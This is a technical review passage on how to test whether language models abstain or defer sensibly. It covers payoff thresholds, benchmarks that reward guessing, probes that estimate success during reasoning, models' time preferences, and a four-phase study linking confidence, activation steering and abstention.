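If deferring to a teammate carries no penalty, the model should answer whenever it is at least as likely to be right as the teammate. A penalty for deferring lowers that threshold, so the model should sometimes answer even though the teammate is more likely to be right. Suppose the teammate is right 60% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer earns 0. A penalty of 0.1 points then lowers the threshold from 60% to 50%. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the same penalty lowers the threshold only to 55%.

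When there is no penalty for asking, *R* and *L* drop out of the rule. A larger penalty for errors then has no effect on when the model should defer, because it applies equally to the teammate's errors. An experimenter can move the threshold only by changing the teammate's accuracy or the penalty for asking.

The instructions also need to state whose errors count. If the team loses a point when the model is wrong but nothing when the teammate is, deferring without a penalty to a teammate who is right 60% of the time is worth an average of 0.6 points. With *s* = 0.6 and *L* = 1, the rule for abstaining gives a threshold of 80% instead of 60%.

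Wu and colleagues give deferring to a doctor as a reason to refuse medical questions, but they score every refusal as 0. If the doctor's answers were scored by their rule, +1 when right and −8 when wrong, and deferring carried no penalty of its own, deferring would average 0 points only if the doctor was right eight times out of nine. A doctor who was right 95% of the time would average 0.55 points, so a score of 0 would make deferring to that doctor look less attractive than it is.

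### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or abstaining. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They prove that guessing is always better than abstaining under these payoffs. Abstaining earns 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0. The proof holds even if the model can search the web, because some searches will fail to settle the question.

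"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but a reply that does not help the user may still get only 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing invented facts may get 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

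| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models weren't told how answers would be scored, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would score −56.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8. When both models were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and scored slightly higher than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the first comparison was therefore due to guessing less often, not a lack of knowledge.

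Kalai and colleagues propose stating the payoffs or the threshold in each question's instructions, which they call an open rubric. They want established benchmarks to adopt the change, since specialised tests of false statements rarely reach the main leaderboards. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers and explained the scoring in their instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that stating the threshold lets a single model adapt to every penalty and do best under all of them, whereas with a hidden threshold a cautious model does best under one penalty and a bold one under another.

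To test the incentives, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard. The safeguard had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged that the two answers disagreed. When the scoring was unstated, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated threshold of 50%, it raised every model's average score by 0.03 to 0.12 points per question.

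The safeguard also raised scores slightly when the models were told that errors carried no penalty, but that comparison used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers because abstaining was pointless. When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point per error without telling the models, the safeguard still improved all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The open rubric also lets a model adjust its choices to the penalty.

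### Objections to changing the benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests that leave the scoring rule unstated are closer to ordinary use. A model that abstains well when the prompt states the penalty for errors may still misjudge how serious an error would be when the prompt doesn't. Grading answers only as correct, wrong or abstain also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess…".

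Ravikumar supports reform, but considers the objection that it is unnecessary because further training has already improved abstention without any change to the leaderboards. He replies that these gains are incomplete and cites an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models. The experiment shows that training can damage abstention, but not that changing the benchmarks would repair it. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues does not show this either, because it measures which technique a scoring rule favours, not whether developers would build different models in response.

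Ravikumar also rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models, with penalties of 1 and 2 for each wrong answer. A system that always abstained would have beaten all eight at both penalties, because the best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, got only 47% of its attempted questions right. A leaderboard topped by a system that never answers is little help in judging what the models can do. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores across a range of thresholds, which also lets readers choose the error penalty that suits their field.

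### Choosing the thresholds

A threshold tests a model's judgment only if the model's chance of being right is above the threshold on some questions and below it on others. Suppose we estimate, from trials in which the model must answer, that a set of 400 questions contains 100 on which it has a 35% chance of being right, 100 at 55%, 100 at 75% and 100 at 95%. With thresholds of 45%, 65% and 85%, a model that follows the rule should answer 300, 200 and 100 questions respectively, while one that ignores the payoffs will answer about the same number each time.

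Penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 would be a poor choice for the same questions. They set thresholds of 9% and 33%, so the model should answer all 400 questions in both conditions, and it would be correct not to change its behavior. Penalties of 10 and 100 set thresholds of 91% and 99%, which are close together despite the tenfold difference in penalty and would affect only the easiest hundred questions. It is better to choose evenly spaced thresholds first and then work out the payoffs. The simplest way is to use no penalty and award 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 points for abstaining.

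Overconfidence complicates the choice of thresholds because a model's estimates may be well above its real success rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the mean stated confidence of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested ranged from 51% to 94%. Qwen3-Next-Think had the highest mean, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 82 percentage points on average. If a model's estimates all lie between 85% and 100%, they imply that it should answer every question at thresholds of 50% and 75%, even if it is usually wrong. Those thresholds would expose its overconfidence but could not show whether it responds to payoffs. Testing that requires thresholds within the range of its estimates, such as 88%, 92% and 96%.

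Errors in the answer key limit how high the threshold can usefully go. Ravikumar cites a review that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If each error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked right on only 93.5% of them. At a penalty of 19, which sets the threshold at 95%, it would lose about 0.3 points per question on average. An experimenter who wants thresholds this high should check the answer key first.

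A few extra conditions make the results easier to interpret. Payoffs of +1/0/0 and 0/−1/0 check comprehension, and two sets of payoffs with the same threshold, such as +1/−3/0 and +1/0/+0.75, check for framing effects. Stating the threshold along with the payoffs on some trials shows whether the model fails only because it cannot work out the threshold itself.

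## Choosing when the option is offered and when the reward comes

Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test before they saw the four images. The dolphin could skip a tone while deciding how to classify it, and Kornell, Son and Terrace's monkeys placed their bets after answering. These are prospective, concurrent and retrospective judgments, respectively. An experimenter can offer a language model the sure alternative at any of these moments, and the timing determines what information the model can use. The experimenter must also decide when to tell the model what its choices earned, which determines what it can learn during the experiment.

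### When the option is offered

Suppose an experimenter offers the sure alternative before showing the question about the Rosenblatt Award, and says only that the next question concerns science prizes. The model's decision to abstain can then reflect a low estimate of its own accuracy on science prizes, but not an estimate of whether it can name this winner. An offer this early is mainly useful as a baseline. If the model chooses just as well before seeing the questions as after, its later choices may depend only on the topic.

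If the offer comes with the question but without the four names, the model can check whether it recalls the winner. This is closest to the prospective judgment of Hampton's monkeys. Because the model has not seen the answers, the option to abstain does not compete with them, but the wording of the question can still act as a surface cue. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Quit* that models often choose their words partly at random, so the question alone may give little indication of which line of reasoning the model will follow or where it will go wrong. A model that solves a certain problem on 60% of its attempts can't tell from the problem whether the next attempt will succeed.

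Kumaran and colleagues listed abstaining as option 5, after the four names. The names give the model more information, since it may recognise a winner it could not recall. They also bring back response competition. An unsure model might put a probability of 19% on each name and 24% on option 5. If it picks the most probable option, it abstains, even if it would put 24% on option 5 for any question.

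When the option to abstain or defer comes after the answer, the model makes a retrospective judgment. It can inspect what it wrote, and the experimenter has an answer to grade on every trial. However, good choices may show only that the model is skilled at grading answers in general, unless it also judges its own answers better than a second model can.

Subias and colleagues note that prospective and retrospective judgments seem to rely on different mechanisms in animals, and they recommend testing a species with several methods. Using several methods also makes sense for models, because a model that makes good decisions about abstaining after it has answered may make poor ones when it has seen only the question.

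An experimenter can also make the offer to abstain unpredictable, as Kiani and Shadlen did, and withhold it until the model has finished reasoning, because a model told at the start that it can abstain may do less work on a hard problem.

### Abstaining during reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the option to abstain can also stay open while they work. Davidov and colleagues treat abstaining as an extra action available at every token. Abstaining ends the response and earns a fixed reward *s* between 0 and 1, while a finished response earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model receives no reward or penalty before it abstains or finishes.

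The expected value of continuing is therefore the probability that the finished answer will be correct:

V = P(final answer correct | question and text so far)

The rule is to stop as soon as *V* falls below *s*. This is the indifference threshold for payoffs of +1/0/*s*, applied at every token. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and a solution starts with a 70% chance of success, which drops to 20% after an algebra mistake. Stopping there earns 0.5 points, while continuing would earn 0.2 on average.

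Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect knowledge of *V*, this rule earns at least as much on average as never abstaining, and at least as much as deciding once from the question alone. It does not always beat a decision at a fixed later point, because a solution that looks bad may recover. Suppose *V* falls to 0.4 and will soon either rise to 0.8 or drop to 0, with equal probability. The rule stops at once and earns 0.5. A model that waited could continue if *V* rose and abstain if it dropped, for an average of 0.65. Waiting doesn't reduce the reward here because the payoffs include no penalty for extra tokens. Stopping early is easier to justify where computing time is expensive.

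In practice nobody knows *V*, so Davidov and colleagues estimated it with a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal state at each token. They had the model write complete solutions, marked the final answers, and gave every token in a solution the same label, 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They then trained the probe to minimise

−r log(V̂) − (1 − r) log(1 − V̂)

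where *r* is the label and *V̂* is the probe's estimate. If 30 out of 100 solutions that pass through the same state end correctly, the average of this quantity is lowest when the probe outputs 0.3. Training therefore pushes the estimate towards the true probability of success.

The tests used two small open models, Phi-3-mini from Microsoft and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from Alibaba. The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, when each method abstained on 90% of the problems. The two middle columns show the best competing method of each kind.

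| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Decision from the question alone | Decision after 100 tokens | Decision at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

This accuracy comes with very low coverage. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3-mini would answer 100 and get 64 right, compared with about 160 right if it never abstained. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems and where both models already scored close to 88%, abstaining on 10% of problems raised selective accuracy to 92%.

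Deciding from the question alone saves the most computation, because the model never starts on the problems it skips. When the model abstained on 10% of problems, a rule that checked every token saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone. At 90% abstention, it saved 92% to 95% as many. On average, this rule stopped the model within the first half of a solution.

Davidov and colleagues trained the probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other, to check whether it had only learned which kinds of problem in one collection tend to go badly. It still beat every competing method. The probe may still have used general features of the text, such as length. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so the number of tokens written so far could help it predict a wrong solution.

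In these experiments, the probe and an outside rule determine when to stop. The model is not told about the offer and never chooses to abstain. The results show that its internal state carries information about whether it will succeed, much as the neurons Kiani and Shadlen recorded did, but not that the model can use this information. When Davidov and colleagues asked the same models "Can you correctly answer this question?", the replies separated solvable from unsolvable problems poorly, and abstaining based on them often did not improve accuracy. To test the model's own judgment during reasoning, an experimenter would have to tell it the payoffs in advance and let it abstain in writing at any point.

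Because the abstention rate is set in advance, the selective accuracy tables depend only on how the probe ranks the solutions. They therefore measure discrimination, and would be the same even if every estimate were too high. If *s* is a real payoff, such as the value of passing the problem to a person, the estimates must also be calibrated. Davidov and colleagues found that calibration could be improved.

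### When the model learns what it earned

A model has nothing to learn from during the experiment if the prompt states the payoffs, each question starts a new conversation, and the model never sees its results. Its choices then depend on the prompt and its training, which makes this the cleanest setup for testing whether a model can already judge its own knowledge.

Reporting the result after each question in the same conversation lets the model learn without any change to its parameters. Models differ in how well they do this, as a scheduling task in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) showed. A model had up to 100 attempts to match workers with tasks without knowing the preferences on either side. After each attempt it received at least one "blocking pair", a worker and a task that would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. Weaker models kept proposing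 schedules that were blocked by pairs they had already seen. At the hardest level, the rate of these repeats accounted for 86% of the variation in scores among eight models.

In an abstention experiment, this kind of learning can look like self-knowledge. Suppose half the questions are about chemistry, where a model gets 90% right, and half are about local history, where it gets 30% right. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. If the model answers everything, it averages 0.2 points per question. After a few dozen results it may learn to abstain on all history questions, which raises its average to 0.6. A model that abstained only when its answer would be wrong would average 0.76. Abstaining by topic therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain without any judgment of individual answers. Comparing free and forced trials within each topic would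 reveal this rule, as it did with the pigeons.

Experimenters working with animals delayed feedback to the end of a block partly to prevent such learning. This works less well on a language model that still has the whole block in its context. If the model receives a list of results at the end, it can match each result to its question as easily as if the results had come one at a time. If it receives only a single total for the block, it can learn that it has been too bold or too cautious overall, but not which questions it should have skipped. The model could still learn a rule about topics from the totals if some blocks contain mostly chemistry and others mostly history, so each block should contain the same mixture.

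Steyvers and Peters note that the way feedback is given can also change how a person or model calibrates confidence, depending on what each is optimising. For instance, someone who is mainly told about their confident errors has reason to report low confidence even when they are usually right.

Rewards in training change the model itself. Steyvers and Peters cite work in which researchers rewarded a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener, after which its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Training can also teach the model rules about types of question, using far more examples than fit in one conversation. The model keeps such rules after training, so withholding feedback during a test does not show that the model isn't using one. The best check is to test the trained model on types of question that did not appear in its training.

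### Waiting as a wager

Experimenters can use the delay before a reward to measure confidence. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, showed rats stripes hidden in visual noise. A rat reported whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical by touching its nose to the left or right side of a touchscreen. A random 70% of correct choices earned a reward, after a varying delay. The rat could keep waiting for the reward or give up and start a new trial.

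*Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* explains that waiting is a wager because it uses time the rat could spend trying for another reward. A rat that suspects it chose wrongly should therefore give up early. The waiting time gives the experimenter a graded measure instead of a yes or no, and every trial also produces an answer to score. Some primate experiments use a similar retrospective test in which, to collect a reward, the animal must move to another place before it hears whether it was right.

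The rats waited 4.7 seconds longer on average after correct choices than after errors. They also waited longer when the stripes were clearer, even after errors, but this alone shows only that they responded to the stimulus. A better test compares trials with equally clear stripes that ended with the rat giving up. In these trials, longer waits were weakly correlated with higher accuracy at the two clearer levels (correlations of 0.19), and there was no relationship at the least clear level. Waiting time was therefore somewhat informative about the rat's own success, but much of it reflected how easy the stimulus was.

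Stolyarova and colleagues also temporarily silenced two brain areas. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex made the rats wait 3.5 seconds longer on average and made their waits depend less on how clear the stripes were. Silencing the basolateral amygdala made them wait 4.6 seconds less at every level of clarity. Neither affected how often the rats chose correctly. General patience and the link between waiting and confidence can therefore change separately, and an experimenter who looks only at average waits would confuse them.

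Waits also depend on what the animal expects to gain. *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions* describes a task in which a tone signalled to 291 rats how much water was on offer, from 5 to 80 microlitres. The rats could wait for it or opt out, and on 15% to 25% of trials the water never came. How long they waited depended partly on whether recent offers had been generally large or small. A long wait therefore indicates confidence only if the size of the reward and the value of starting again stay the same.

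Steyvers and Peters compare how long rats wait with the token probabilities of language models, since both are indirect signs of confidence. But a rat that waits gives up time it could have used for something else, while a model gives up nothing by putting a high probability on a token.

### Promised delays

An experimenter could tell a model that the points it earns for abstaining will arrive in a month. The model does no computing between messages, so it doesn't experience the month, and usually nothing in the experiment happens a month later. If the promised delay changes the model's choice, the model may be reproducing how people choose or predicting what its user would want.

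A model's explanations can support the same conclusion. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gives an example in which a model switched to 20 cents in four weeks once the one-week offer fell to 16 cents. The model's explanation attributed the switch to "a common pattern in intertemporal choice where people balance time and value". Such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused the choice, but it describes human behaviour and does not mention any experience of waiting.

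Researchers have measured how models choose between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars immediately and an amount from 500 to 30,000 dollars after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as the immediate 1,000 dollars. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly later, as it does for many people. On an exponential curve, the reward would lose the same fraction of its value every month.

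Fish and colleagues asked 16 models to choose for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale where 1 means a single rate explains every choice, consistency ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, and newer models tended to score higher. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the 15 models tested this way chose correctly at least 94% of the time. These models can evidently handle delays systematically, but the task concerns a user's money, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would treat its own reward differently if it came late.

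Other models' choices are not orderly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted the choices of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d · d + b_p · r)

where *d* is the extra delay, *r* is how much larger the later reward is in relative terms, and σ turns the sum into a probability. If delay makes a reward less attractive, *b_d* should be negative. For Qwen3-4B, the fit ran the other way, and longer delays required less compensation. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

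Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without writing out its reasoning. They offered it $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave a deadline by which the money had to arrive. With deadlines of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger one 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the larger reward made almost no difference. Among 29 other models, only the smaller Claude models and leading commercial ones such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

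Models can also seem very patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models' discount rates on a standard questionnaire were three to eight times lower than people's. A low rate is hard to interpret without a check like the deadline test, because a model that treats a delay as just another number could produce the same result as one that values the future highly.

### Testing a delayed sure alternative

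None of these studies offers a delayed reward as the alternative to answering a question, and the literature on models' time preferences does not seem to include such an experiment. The experiment would need to separate a model's reaction to the word "later" from a sensible response to lost time.

One way is to give the model a limited time budget that waiting uses up. Suppose a model has 100 units of time, needs 10 units for each question and averages 0.7 points per question. A unit of time is then worth about 0.07 points. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.65. The experimenter can delay the reward for abstaining, for answering, for both or for neither. A delay applies whether or not the answer is right, and the model can do nothing else until it ends. In half the conditions, the delay uses 2 units, which lowers the expected score by about 0.14 points.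 In the other half, the prompt describes a month's delay that doesn't affect the budget or the final score.

| Delayed payoff | Threshold if waiting uses the budget | Threshold if the delay is only described |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 65% |
| Abstaining only | 51% | 65% |
| Answering only | 79% | 65% |
| Both | 65% | 65% |

These thresholds are right for a model that maximizes its score under a known budget. If the model also moves its threshold when the delay is only described, it is counting the promised month against the delayed reward, even though waiting doesn't lower its score. When both payoffs come late, the delays cancel out, so a model that abstains less may be reacting to any mention of delay near the option to abstain.

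The experimenter would cross these eight conditions with two or three payoffs for abstaining, and use forced trials to estimate how likely the model is to be right on each question. Each budget should start in a new conversation, with no results shown until the end, and the order of the options should vary. Before the main test, the model should choose between the same number of points now and later, and between a reward that can arrive before a deadline and one that cannot. If a model fails either check, its response to a delay is not evidence about its confidence.

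## Measuring confidence separately from the decision to abstain

To tell whether a model abstains because it is unsure, an experimenter needs to know how confident it was. A trial in which the model may abstain is poorly suited to measuring that confidence, because adding the option to abstain changes the probabilities researchers use to estimate it.

Suppose a model that must answer puts 50% on one name, 20% on each of two others and 10% on the last. The experimenter then adds an option to abstain, and the model puts 40% on it. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, the top name drops to 30% even if the relative probabilities of the four names haven't changed. Dividing by the 60% left for the names restores the original 50%, but only if those relative probabilities have stayed the same.

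A model's favoured answer often changes when it is allowed to abstain. In a Google DeepMind experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues found differences even after making this correction. The name that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, favoured on a forced trial was still its favourite on 77.5% of the questions it later answered, but on only 66.9% of those it later skipped. They interpret this as a sign that models reassess the options before abstaining. The gap could also arise because the model is less sure on the questions it skips, so a small disturbance more easily changes its favourite.

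Reading confidence from free trials can also hide an effect. In one phase, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied. When they took confidence from forced trials, abstention correlated at −0.69 with confidence and 0.63 with the threshold. When they took confidence from the free trials, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. Someone who saw only the free trials might conclude that GPT-4o had largely ignored the threshold, even though the threshold had already altered the probabilities.

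The experiment therefore had four phases. Phase 1 measured the model's confidence on trials where it had to answer, and Phase 2 tested whether that confidence predicted abstention on trials where it could decline. Phase 3 altered the model's internal state, and Phase 4 varied the threshold in the instructions. GPT-4o was the main subject except in Phase 3, which used Gemma because it required access to the model's internals.

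### Phase 1: confidence on forced trials

The questions came from SimpleQA, which normally has no answer options, so Kumaran and colleagues had a smaller model write three wrong answers to each question: one similar to the correct answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. They used 1,000 questions for the experiment and another 1,000 to calibrate the confidence scores. GPT-4o's confidence was the probability it assigned to the number of the option it chose.

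GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too high, so Kumaran and colleagues corrected them by temperature scaling. A language model gives each option a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number τ first:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

A τ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. To choose τ, the experimenter sorts answers to the calibration questions into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct. The best τ minimizes the average gap, weighted by bin size. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, which would lower a 98% probability on one option to 53% if the rest were split equally among the other options. On the experimental questions, scaling cut GPT-4o's average gap from about 26 percentage points to 4.

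Scaling keeps the four options of a question in the same order. Kumaran and colleagues say it also preserves the ranking of confidence values in general, but with more than two options it can change the ranking across questions. Suppose a model gives its top option 62% in one question and splits the rest equally, while in another it gives its top option 60%, a second option 38% and the other two 1% each. Scaling with τ = 4.1 lowers these top values to 33% and 38%, reversing their order. An experimenter should therefore measure discrimination again after scaling.

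GPT-4o's discrimination score, where 0.5 is chance, is 0.90 in the main text but 0.746 in the supplement for the 1,000 experimental questions. The other three models show similar gaps. The lower value applies here because it covers the questions on which GPT-4o later chose whether to abstain.

Temperature scaling also can't identify errors that a model makes consistently. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on less familiar topics they mostly tracked how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option. They were therefore much too high when a model reliably chose the same wrong answer. The probability GPT-4o puts on its chosen option also measures concentration. Scaling can lower that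 probability on all questions, but it treats a confident error exactly like an equally confident correct answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence in a separate pass. They showed the model the question, the options and its own Phase 1 answer, and asked it to choose one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The offer to abstain could not affect this rating, because they had not shown it to the model.

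### Phase 2: predicting who abstains, and when

When GPT-4o could abstain, it got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and skipped the rest. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for an error, which the prompt did not state. The aim of this phase was to explain the abstentions, using a logistic regression:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

Here σ turns the sum into a probability, confidence comes from the forced trials, and β₀, β_C and β_D are fitted to the choices. A negative β_C means the model abstains less when it is more confident. With confidence as the only predictor, β₀ was 2.746 and β_C was −4.871, so GPT-4o would abstain on 69% of questions at 40% confidence, 46% at 60% confidence and 24% at 80% confidence.

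The indifference point is the confidence at which the fitted probability of abstaining is 50%. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77% for GPT-4o. That figure is rough, because a fit with all the predictors gives about 77%, but the coefficients for confidence alone give 56% (2.746 / 4.871). Neither threshold can be judged correct or incorrect, since the prompt set no payoffs. It told the model it was "better to be safe than sorry", and milder wording might have lowered the figure.

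Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether something other than confidence could explain the choices. The table shows how much each predictor, used alone, improved the fit over a model that assumes the same chance of abstaining on every question. An improvement of 100% would mean perfect prediction.

| Predictor | How they measured it | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Scaled probability of the chosen option on the forced trial | 10.6% |
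| Difficulty | GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options reshuffled | 1.9% |
| Content of the question | Ten numbers summarising its meaning and structure | 1.7% |
| Available knowledge | Similarity between the question and Wikipedia text | 0.5% |

Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other three, and its standardised effect in a combined model was about ten times that of any other single predictor. But the control for content was weak because its ten numbers retained only 23% of the variation in the full numerical description of the questions. A surface cue could therefore have influenced GPT-4o without appearing in those numbers. All the predictors together gave an improvement of only 13.9%, leaving most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

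GPT-4o's average success on a question, the measure of difficulty here, only weakly predicts whether it will abstain. This fits the small rise in its accuracy when it could choose which questions to answer.

### Phase 3: steering the internal state

Confidence might predict abstention without causing it. Kumaran and colleagues tested for causation with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activations while it runs.

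They built the pattern from Gemma's free trials on a separate set of questions, using only trials on which Gemma had answered correctly. For each trial they calculated a margin:

m = highest probability among options 1 to 4 − probability of option 5

The researchers selected 25 trials from those with the largest margins and 25 from those with the smallest, balanced so that no answer position dominated. Gemma's confidence averaged 64% in the large-margin group and 29% in the small-margin group. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token within each group, then subtracted the small-margin average from the large-margin average. The difference is the high-confidence vector, and its negative is the low-confidence vector.

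Kumaran and colleagues added either the low-confidence or the high-confidence vector at a single layer while Gemma responded to 500 new questions. They scaled the vector to between 1.5% and 6% of the typical size of the activations. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

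Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than how accurate its answers were. Under low-confidence steering, it answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If the second set of questions included all of the first, Gemma got about 51% of the additional ones right, so the questions it skipped under low-confidence steering were not much harder for it than the ones it answered.

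### What the mediation analysis measures

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect occurs through each possible route. Kumaran and colleagues considered two routes by which steering might affect abstention. Steering might shift probability from option 5 to the answers, which they call confidence redistribution, or change how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence, which they call a policy shift.

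For each route, they multiplied the effect of steering on the intermediate quantity by the effect of that quantity on abstention. One unit of steering increased confidence redistribution, the shift of probability towards the answers, by 0.11, and a shift of 1 changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15, which gives a product of about −0.55. The total effect of steering was −0.82, so confidence redistribution accounted for 67.1% of it. The policy shift accounted for 26.2%, and a direct effect of −0.32, or 39% of the total, remained after accounting for both routes. The percentages add up to more than 100% because effects in a logistic model do not simply sum, so the percentages indicate relative importance at best.

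The measure of the main route has a bigger problem. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained whenever option 5 was more probable than every answer. For example, if Gemma puts 30% on its most probable name and 35% on option 5, it abstains. If steering changes these figures to 38% and 25%, it answers. The analysis records a shift of 0.18 towards the answers, which is the change in the gap that determines whether Gemma abstains. A vector that only made Gemma less likely to print "5" would produce the same shift, and the analysis would also attribute its effect largely to confidence redistribution.

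The way the vector was derived raises the same doubt. The two groups of trials used to derive it differed in confidence, but also in how close Gemma came to abstaining. Option 5 averaged 12% in one group and 27% in the other. Kumaran and colleagues deliberately used free trials because researchers usually derive a steering vector from the setting in which they apply it. But a vector derived from these trials may carry a tendency to choose option 5 as well as a level of confidence.

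Two changes would separate them. The experimenter could build the vector from forced trials, which have no option 5, and see whether it still alters abstention on free trials. The experimenter could also give the abstain option a different number, to see whether the vector acts on abstaining or only on the number 5. If the vector passed both tests and also raised Gemma's stated confidence on forced trials, the case that confidence causes the choice would be much stronger.

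### Phase 4: thresholds in the instructions

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues prompted the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be correct, then to give the answer if the estimate was above *T*% and choose option 5 otherwise. They varied *T* from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, which gave 11,000 trials for GPT-4o. They added *T* to the logistic regression and still used the confidence from Phase 1.

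From the fit they calculated the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out the small effect of difficulty, it is

T₅₀ = scale × confidence + shift

A model that followed the instructions exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so at 80% confidence it would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. Each extra point of confidence raised its switching threshold by 1.8 points, but the large negative shift made it cautious overall. At 80% confidence, it switched at a threshold of about 46%, and below about 54% confidence it was more likely to abstain than answer at any threshold.

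The policy temperature measures how gradually the model switches from answering to abstaining as the threshold rises. A value near 0 would mean that the model always answers below its switching point and always abstains above it. GPT-4o had a policy temperature of 31 percentage points. When its confidence is 80%, its fitted chance of abstaining rises from 18% at a threshold of 0 to only 85% at a threshold of 100%. A model that followed the threshold exactly would jump from never abstaining to always abstaining at a threshold of 80%.

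Both confidence and the threshold therefore influenced GPT-4o's choices, with standardised effects of about equal size. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on the answered questions by only about 1.1 percentage points.

### Stated confidence adds something

Stated confidence was much worse than the scaled probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. It scored between 0.53 and 0.60 across the four models, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities. But it still helped predict abstention. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, the probabilities and control variables together improved the fit by 15.3%, and adding stated confidence raised this to 21.5%. Stated confidence contributed independently for all four models in both Phase 2 and Phase 4, although its contribution was tiny for DeepSeek in Phase 4.

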